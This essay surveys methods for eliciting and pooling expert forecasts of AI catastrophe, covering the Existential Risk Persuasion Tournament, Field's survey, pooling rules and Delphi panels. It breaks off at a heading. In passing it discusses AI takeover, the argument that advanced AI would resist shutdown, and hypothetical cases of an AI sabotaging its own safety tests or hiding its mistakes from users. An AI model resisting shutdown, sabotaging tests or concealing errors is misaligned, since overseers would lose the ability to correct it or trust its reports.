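# Methods for Recording and Resolving Expert Disagreement about AI Risk

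## What do experts disagree about when they disagree about AI risk?

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it threatens humanity as a whole. Many have estimated the chance that AI will cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, at the high end of these estimates with 99%, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, at the low end with effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with LeCun, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

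Each of these numbers is a *credence*: a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. A credence of 10% is more like a bet than a measured frequency, because the century can't be repeated to count how often catastrophe occurs. Researchers call their credences about AI catastrophe "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating one. People judge for themselves how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control.

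*Expert elicitation*, the more disciplined alternative, is a set procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, usually as probabilities with written reasons. The organisers fix the wording of each question and the date it refers to, choose who answers, and keep the reasons with the numbers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest forecasting tournament on these questions so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, writing with the Institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters among its 169 participants. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. The experts worked on particular dangers such as nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI,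 and about 30 were AI specialists.

Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them.

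Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for a long time, so the organisers needed another way to reward careful forecasting. They used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers and earned more the closer they came. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, gives the median final forecasts on AI.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
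|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups gave nearly the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004%, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic about every risk. The superforecasters also took the technology seriously. They expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2060, and the experts expected it in 2046.

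Four months of paid argument changed very little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no embarrassing result is likely to arrive soon. In support they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near one, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. (On the nearer questions that had come due by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, as the Institute found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.)

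The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure therefore comes from a few dozen AI specialists who were willing to spend months on the subject, and a different group might have given another number.

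### Two forecasts from 2026

Some recent statements are far more alarming than anything in the table. Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. Opening a lecture series in Toronto that November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

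*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a standing panel that the Institute polled in April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of its coming by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' median probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Patel (2026), summarising his interview with Christiano in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees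 a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down.

These people may be less far apart than their dates suggest, for two reasons, though these are unlikely to explain a gap of decades. Christiano spoke six months after the panel answered, and said that the previous three to six months had alarmed him. An AI system could also be dangerous well before it beats top professionals in *every* desk job at a reasonable price. To find what else explains the gap, one has to examine the parts of the disagreement separately.

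### Five sources of disagreement

Two people can give different probabilities of "doom" because they mean different things by it. The word sometimes means extinction, and sometimes includes a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of it. Christiano says a takeover has happened when AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require any deaths, so a takeover that killed nobody would count for him but not in the XPT. The same problem arises with the numbers of a single person. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Christiano's p(doom) as about 50%; in November 2026 he gave even odds of takeover within three years at full speed, and about 10% for the next year. These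 numbers estimate different quantities, and quoting one without its event, date and conditions loses most of the information.

Experts who agree on what the terms mean may still expect different outcomes. The XPT asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. AI experts gave this a 25% chance and superforecasters 2% to 3%, although the two groups had fairly similar expectations of what AI systems would be able to do. They disagreed about whether those abilities would lead to a sudden transformation or a slow one, held back by regulation and habit. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a similar disagreement over its own results. Experts who look at the same measurements of how well AI does AI research still disagree about what these imply for the pace of progress, and METR joined the Forecasting Research Institute in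 a pilot survey to find out exactly where their views differ.

Experts who know the same facts can still disagree about how far to trust an argument that goes beyond what has been observed. One example is the argument that an advanced AI system will resist being switched off, whatever its goal, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Field borrows a distinction from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an "engineering" approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a "philosophy" approach, which reasons about the limit of very advanced systems and allows thought experiments. Someone who takes the philosophy approach may find the shutdown argument close to decisive, while someone who takes the engineering approach wants to see this happen, and to see it get worse as systems improve. One of Field's respondents, annoyed by a reading that projected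 AI progress forward from a graph, wrote, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that."

Then there are values. Christiano holds that a takeover would be terrible even if everybody lived through it, because it would end human self-determination. Somebody who cares about deaths and suffering, and not much about who governs, could accept all of Christiano's probabilities and still think the outcome less dreadful. No experiment bears on that. (The reverse also happens: in the XPT, experts and superforecasters disagreed about the size of the risk, yet when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the various dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share.)

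Some of the disagreement comes from ignorance. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and no reliable proxies for the distant outcomes, so forecasters can't check their accuracy the next day as weather forecasters can. Estimates can also depend heavily on the format of the question. In a survey of the public that ran alongside the XPT, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Institute thought the tournament's participants were less prone to this, which is plausible, but the effect could be much smaller among them and still be large.

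### Field's survey of AI experts

Severin Field's survey is one of the few attempts to find out what underlies experts' estimates of AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9% were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Respondents rated how familiar they were with various concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

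The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", tend to believe that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who hold one belief in a cluster are more likely to hold the others, so an argument that seems to be about whether we can switch AI off may really be about what kind of thing an AI system is.

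Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. The shutdown argument rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. About 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which understates familiarity. Respondents who knew the vocabulary tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew the term *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

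The data only weakly support Field's suggestion that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity with the research than to disagreement with its premises. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have a reason to read the literature. And the safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could attribute concern to ignorance too.

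Field tried something closer to an experiment. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology and one was a neutral news story. Opinions shifted too little to distinguish the change from chance. We might expect a larger shift if missing information were the main cause of disagreement, but reading for under five minutes is a weak intervention.

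The survey also shows that agreement with a single statement can reveal little about a respondent's view of AI risk. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Tractable and auditable disputes

No method will resolve all of these disagreements. Agreement is also a poor measure of a method's success, because people can agree out of fatigue or politeness. Two other tests of success are more useful.

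A dispute is *tractable* if the parties can say what they disagree about and what finding would change their minds. Disputes over words quickly become tractable once somebody writes the definitions down. Disputes over forecasts become tractable when the parties can name an event that they expect with different probabilities and that would change their minds. A pure dispute over values is not tractable, but it helps the parties to discover that they disagree about values.

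A dispute is *auditable* if an outsider can use its record to trace who held which view, when, on what evidence, and why any views changed. The outsider might be a minister who has to act on the experts' advice, or a historian who wants to know what the experts missed.

A dispute can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose two researchers at an AI company disagree about whether a new model will conceal its mistakes from users. Their dispute is tractable, because they agree on an experiment and each says which result would change their mind. They run the experiment and one of them concedes, but they write nothing down. A year later, an inspector asks why the company released the model and has no way to learn that the researchers had disagreed about it.

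The XPT has the opposite problem. Its organisers kept dated forecasts and more than five million words of reasons, and published a report of some 800 pages. The record has gaps (the organisers collected too few early forecasts on the short-range questions to see whether opinions converged), but an outsider can find out what each group believed in October 2022 and why. It is much harder to find out what would change their minds. Karger's team looked for near-term questions on which the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried expected different things, and found almost none. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2023 project in which sceptics and concerned experts searched for such questions together.

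## What is lost when expert opinions are averaged?

By the end of that 2023 project, the median concerned expert put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. A minister who asks how big the risk is will probably want one figure. Combining several people's probabilities into one number is called *pooling*, and when people disagree this much, the usual ways of doing it give very different answers.

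### The pooling rules

Suppose that n experts give the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The *arithmetic mean*, or linear pool, is their ordinary average:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers run from lowest to highest. If p(k) stands for the k-th lowest answer:

median = p((n + 1)/2) when n is odd, and [p(n/2) + p(n/2 + 1)] / 2 when n is even

The *geometric mean of odds*, or logarithmic pool, starts by turning each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25. It then takes the n-th root of the product of the odds and turns the result back into a probability:

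o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = o / (1 + o)

Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the experts' odds, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents as perhaps the most natural way to see the rule. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is as large as the step from 1% to about 9%.

If two equal-sized camps of experts give probabilities of 20% and 0.12%, the arithmetic mean is (0.2 + 0.0012) / 2, or about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, 0.25 and 0.0012, is 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%. The median depends on who takes part. With eleven concerned experts and ten sceptics it is 20%, but if one concerned expert changes sides it drops to 0.12%.

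Nobody in either camp believes the arithmetic mean of 10% or the geometric mean of odds, 1.7%. A sceptic would say that 10% is more than eighty times too high, and a concerned expert would say that 1.7% is more than ten times too low. The two averages are also sensitive to different experts' answers. If the sceptics cut their figure a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.17%. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, however many other experts say 90%.

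An outsider who sees only the 10% average cannot tell whether the panel's experts disagreed or all said 10%, and so cannot tell whether there is a dispute to resolve.

The choice of rule can also decide policy. A government that would pay for a safeguard if the risk exceeded 5% would do so under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean of odds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves that for any two forecasts, both rules give a result on the same side of 50%, so a test that only counts correct yes-or-no calls will never distinguish them. The thresholds that matter for catastrophes, however, are far below 50%.

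### Shared and separate evidence

People may want a pooled number to represent the group fairly, as a vote does, or to make good use of the group's evidence. Dietrich and List (2014), who draw this distinction in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, think the arithmetic mean can be justified as fair but not as a good use of evidence.

That seems slightly too strict, because Tammet et al. describe a case where the arithmetic mean is exactly right. Someone asks a question about "Cambridge" without saying whether they mean the one in England or Massachusetts. If the answer is yes with probability 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the probability of yes is 55%. A minister might likewise believe that one of the two camps in the AI dispute has the right picture of the world, and that each is equally likely to be the one. For that minister, 10% is the correct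 credence, even though no expert holds it.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have seen the same evidence but interpret it differently. Its main advantage is that the result is the same whether experts update on new evidence before or after their opinions are pooled. Suppose researchers catch an AI system sabotaging its own safety tests, and everyone agrees that this is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies everybody's odds by ten. The concerned camp goes from 20% to 71%, the sceptics go from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the arithmetic mean of the new figures is 36%. Taking the arithmetic mean first and then updating it gives 53%. The geometric mean of odds gives 15% in either order.

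Statisticians call this property *external Bayesianity*. Dietrich and List value it because without it, whoever controls the release of a finding could change the group's number by choosing when to release it. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, are less sure that it is desirable. In their example, Daniel thinks that a horse probably won yesterday's race and Fang thinks that it probably lost. The newspaper reports a win, so Daniel's forecast for today's race deserves more weight than Fang's. The 53% above results from the same kind of shift. It is a weighted average of 71% and 1.2%, with about 73% of the weight on the concerned camp because they gave the sabotage a higher probability in advance. Whether this shift is a flaw depends on whether doing better on one unexpected event is enough to justify giving a camp more weight.

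Neither average is right when each expert has separate evidence. If two people start from even odds, look at unrelated evidence and both arrive at 80%, together they have better grounds than either has alone, and the correct answer is 94%. The rule in that case is *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies the odds and divides by the odds from which both started:

o = o₁ × o₂ / o₀

For the two camps, this gives 2.9% if everybody started at 1%, and 0.27% if everybody started at 10%. The experts have never agreed on a starting point, so the rule is of little use. Their evidence also overlaps, because they have read many of the same papers and, in the XPT, spent months exchanging reasons. Of the rules that aim to use the evidence well, the geometric mean of odds probably fits their situation best. But some experts have worked with unreleased models that others have never seen, so no simple rule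 is exact.

### Agreeing on a conclusion for opposite reasons

Most arguments for AI risk have several premises, and pooling expert opinions gives stranger results when experts judge each premise. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that companies build AI systems with goals of their own and that such systems would escape human control. Two experts, Ines and Tomas, treat these premises as independent, meaning that learning about one would not change their view of the other, so each multiplies the two probabilities to get the risk.

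| | Systems have their own goals | Such systems would escape control | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Tomas | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average of the answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Product of the averaged premises | | | 0.25 |

The two experts agree on the probability of the conclusion, but their averaged premises imply a risk of 0.25, nearly three times as high. Reporting all three averages, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.09, is coherent only if the premises are connected, so that the chance that AI systems escape control, given that they have their own goals, is 0.18 instead of 0.5. Neither expert believes the premises are connected. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem showing that averaging nearly always creates such a connection. When two people agree that two claims are independent, the arithmetic mean keeps the claims independent only if one person gets all the weight or they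 already agree on the probability of one of the claims.

Which answer is better depends on whether the same expert is right about every premise. If either Ines or Tomas is right about all of them and we can't tell which, the risk is 0.09. If the two are equally likely to be right about each premise, independently of the other premises, the risk is 0.25.

Legal scholars found the same problem in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects liability, so the verdict depends on whether the court votes on the premises or on the conclusion. List and Pettit also describe three employees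 deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device. A majority accepts each of the three conditions for giving up the pay rise, but all three employees vote against doing so.

Pettit named this the *discursive dilemma*. A group sometimes cannot both respect its members' votes on every question and hold a consistent set of views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, no procedure can meet all of these modest requirements: it works for every combination of consistent opinions, gives a complete and consistent result, decides each question only by the votes on that question, keeps unanimous views, and does not simply copy one person.

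Those results concern yes-or-no judgments, and there are more ways to pool probabilities. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, study groups that pool their opinions on the premises and derive their other opinions from those. Under conditions that would force a yes-or-no procedure to copy one person, they find that a group can still take an ordinary weighted average of its members' probabilities for each premise. They also warn that agreement on a conclusion may be "spurious", because people may not agree on any of the premises behind it.

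The agreement between Ines and Tomas is of that kind. If AI systems turn out to have goals of their own, Ines's estimate of the risk would rise to 10% and Tomas's to 90%. Until then, they would want different research, because Tomas's low estimate depends on companies not building such systems and Ines's depends on people controlling them. If a record contained only their final estimates of 0.09, the question would look settled. A record should therefore keep each person's answer to each premise and whether they consider the premises independent. Readers can use those answers to calculate any pooled estimate, but they can't recover the answers if the record keeps only the pool.

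### Belief and plausibility

Even a single person's probability can combine different states of mind. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that most uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance, not randomness, and that a probability cannot show the difference between them.

Lohn gives the example of a die with three sides you have seen. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. You can be sure of only one star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides certainly have no star, so the *plausibility* of rolling one is 4/6. If asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1, and the gap between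 them is ignorance.

For AI, Lohn suggests writing an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Then:

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N)

If opinions are written as [belief, disbelief, uncertainty], an expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] and an expert at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give the risk a probability of 25%. The first has complete evidence, which mostly points to safety, while the second knows almost nothing. More research might barely change the first expert's estimate but could change the second's a lot.

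Lohn applies this to the two camps' initial probabilities in the 2023 project, 25% for the concerned experts and 0.1% for the sceptics. Triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned experts and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics would give exactly these probabilities, with the same belief in catastrophe. The camps would disagree only about the evidence *against* catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Discovering this would be useful because they could stop arguing about the case for catastrophe. But Lohn invented these triplets to fit the published probabilities, and had seen no study that asked experts about AI in this way.

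Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and shows how much the pooled result depends on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

| What the rest of each answer means | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
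| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts only 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pool | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules are for experts with independent evidence. Both start by measuring conflict, the weight on combinations in which one expert is certain of catastrophe and the other is certain there will be none. In the second row of the table, that is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining weight, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming. The more modest practical recommendation is to keep asking experts for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is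 for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

### Why a decision still needs one number

A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with probabilities, will reply that a minister eventually has to decide. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £20 billion. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 5%. The very ignorant expert's triplet gives an interval from 0.1% to 99.7%, which contains this threshold and so doesn't settle whether to buy. Yet the minister either buys the safeguard or doesn't, and so acts as if the probability were above or below 5%. The Bayesian would prefer to state the probability openly so that people can criticise it.

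One way round this is to decide by plausibility alone, but plausibility is high for anything that nobody has studied, so this would mean funding protection against almost every untested fear. Another is to convert the interval into a probability, but the result depends a good deal on the formula. Lohn's formula turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 25%. Tammet's team describe a standard alternative that gives half of the ignorance to each outcome, which yields about 50%. For an expert with weak evidence of catastrophe and none against it, at [0.25, 0, 0.75], Lohn's formula gives 100%, which is hard to accept as anyone's betting odds.

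The Bayesian argument shows that a decision needs a number, but it doesn't show that the number is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object that forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and nobody knows which past events resemble extinction by AI. They conclude that analysts have to choose those events by intuition. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable. Asking about the strength of the evidence therefore won't make the estimate more reliable, but the minister would learn how unreliable it is and whether waiting for research is likely to help.

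### How accurate averages are

The case for pooling is strongest on questions whose answers arrive soon enough to score. One part of it is simple mathematics. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. For any group and any outcome:

score of the arithmetic mean = average score of the members − variance of their forecasts

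If no catastrophe happens, the camps at 20% and 0.12% have squared errors of 0.04 and almost zero, an average of 0.02, while their arithmetic mean has a squared error of 0.01 (lower is better). If a catastrophe does happen, the camps average 0.819 and the mean scores 0.809. Using the mean is therefore better on average than picking an expert at random, and the gap grows with the disagreement. The mean does not beat the best expert, who is in the 0.12% camp if no catastrophe happens and the 20% camp if one does, but nobody knows in advance which camp that will be.

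Averaging works especially well when errors fall on both sides of the truth. If two forecasters expect a model to score 60 and 80 on a test and it scores 72, they miss by 12 and 8, but their average misses by only 2. Elkin and Pettigrew cite Soll and Larrick's finding that groups often bracket the truth like this. When both forecasters err on the same side, the error of their average forecast equals the average of their two errors, so averaging is no less accurate than choosing one of them at random.

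Asking more experts improves accuracy only if their errors are at least partly independent. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy their answer from the same source, the majority is right 60% of the time. AI experts who read the same forecasts and talk to the same colleagues are somewhere in between.

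In forecasting tournaments, organisers can do better than a plain average. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies, by Baron and colleagues and by Satopää and colleagues, in which *extremizing* improved the scores. Extremizing multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than one, on the reasoning that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. With a factor of 1.5, a group whose members all say 70% becomes a forecast of 78%. Organisers can tune the factor on questions that have already resolved, and they could do this for the many AI questions that resolve within a year or two, such as those about benchmark results or company revenues. The same factor would cut the two camps' pooled estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 1.7% to about 0.2%, but organisers couldn't check whether that was an improvement because there are no past catastrophes to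 test it against.

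## How does the Delphi method work, and does it settle disagreements?

The *Delphi method* gives experts a chance to change their answers before they are pooled. Organisers question a panel several times, keep the members anonymous to each other, and share the group's answers and reasons with the panel between rounds.

RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. In one of its first uses, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to imagine themselves as Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a set amount. The experts filled in five questionnaires, about a week apart. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their last from 167 to 360. The highest estimate had gone from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest, but nobody could say whether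 the answers had also become more accurate.

### Rounds, feedback and stopping rules

In the first round, each expert answers alone and writes down reasons. A facilitator then summarises the answers, usually with a median and a measure of spread, and sets out the main arguments for high and low values without saying who made them. The experts read the summary and either revise their answers or keep them. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

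Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of status. A junior researcher can contradict a famous professor, and the professor can change their mind without embarrassment. Controlled feedback keeps the discussion on the question and stops the most talkative member from dominating it.

The organisers also need a rule for when to stop. Many fix the number of rounds in advance. Others stop at *consensus*, when the answers are close enough together, or at *stability*, when the answers have stopped moving. If ten experts put a risk at 1% and ten put it at 20%, and nobody moves in the next round, the panel is stable but has no consensus. In 1975, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed calling a question stable when the net change between two rounds is less than 15% of the panel. Stability is the better rule for a dispute like the one over AI catastrophe because it lets organisers report a lasting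 split as a result, whereas requiring consensus gives them a reason to keep adding rounds until the minority gets tired of disagreeing.

### Accuracy and conformity

In experiments on questions with known answers, Delphi has mostly outperformed simpler methods. In a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi panels did better than a plain average of individual answers in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. However, Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Many of the experiments also used students and simplified versions of the method, so they are weaker evidence about specialists arguing over their own subject.

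The usual explanation for the gains is that people who know little about a question change their answers more readily than people who know a lot. Their answers move towards those of the more knowledgeable, which improves the group's median. But people also change their answers because they see that they are in the minority, and this produces convergence whether or not the majority is right. When Scheibe's team gave panellists false figures for the group's answers, the panellists shifted towards those figures. Bolger and colleagues found in 2011 that the majority's opinion was the strongest influence on whether forecasters changed their answers.

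The content of the feedback seems to matter. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright showed some panellists only statistics about the group's answers, and showed others the reasons behind them. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate. A narrow range in the last round is therefore weak evidence by itself that a panel learned something. To judge that, a reader also needs the first-round answers and the reasons people gave for changing them.

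### A panel built to draw out opposing positions

Murray Turoff designed the *Policy Delphi* in 1970 for questions with no single correct answer, such as what a government should do. Its organisers look for the full range of positions and the assumptions behind them. They often ask separately how likely a policy is and how desirable it is, which helps separate disputes over forecasts from disputes over values.

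In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi to study European AI regulation in 2024. Of the 203 experts they invited from universities, think tanks, companies and EU institutions, 29 took part, with 22 answering the first round, 19 the second and 12 both. The clearest result was a gap between what the panel wanted and what it expected. For example, 86% thought strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade were desirable, but only 28% thought they were likely. The panel also worried about speed, as 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up and almost nobody welcomed this.

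Respondents gave similar ratings for how risky AI is, but their written answers showed that they had different harms in mind. Some were thinking of harms in the near to medium term, such as a few companies gaining too much power, and others of long-term existential danger. Two people who both tick "significant risk" may therefore want quite different laws.

The study is less informative about whether anyone changed their mind. Ojanen and colleagues told the second-round panel only about general findings, asked mostly new questions, and let new people join. This design suits identifying the positions people hold, but it is closer to two linked surveys than to a debate. The consensus labels are also generous, because the researchers added up the answers in two neighbouring categories and called any total above 80% "high" consensus. On whether governments would severely restrict the largest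 AI models for safety reasons, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% were neutral. This counted as high consensus, although half of that group had taken no side. In the second round, 80% of the panel rejected relying on industry to regulate itself, but only one of the 19 respondents came from industry.

### Discussion without a required consensus

The *IDEA protocol* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. Experts first make private estimates. They then see and discuss each other's answers, often in a live meeting, before making a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. Live discussion loses some of the protection of anonymity, but makes it easier to discover that two people have read a question differently.

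In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the protocol to AI-assisted cybercrime, in a project led by the non-profit SaferAI. They split each type of attack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They asked human experts how AI would change these factors for one type, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They described AI's ability by the hardest task it could solve on either Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had offered rewards for.

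Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached took part. Each answered 50 questions, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of AI ability, in each of two rounds. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Superforecasters led a workshop between the rounds.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because probabilities are capped at 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. It probably also reflects real doubt about how well a score on a hacking test predicts crime. The record also exposed possible mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the one for attacks without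 AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues combined the answers in a way that avoids the problem of Ines and Tomas, whose averaged premises implied a risk that neither believed. The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's answers, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times with other experts. Each run uses only one expert's answers, and the final range of damage estimates includes the disagreement between experts.

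The experts' answers moved closer together. Lorenz and Fritz, who later analysed the same answers, report that a measure of the spread within the panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds. Yet fewer than 1% of the experts' written reasons mentioned the group's average or the feedback. The feedback probably influenced many of the answers, but an outsider who read only the reasons would miss this.

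### The study of 272 experts

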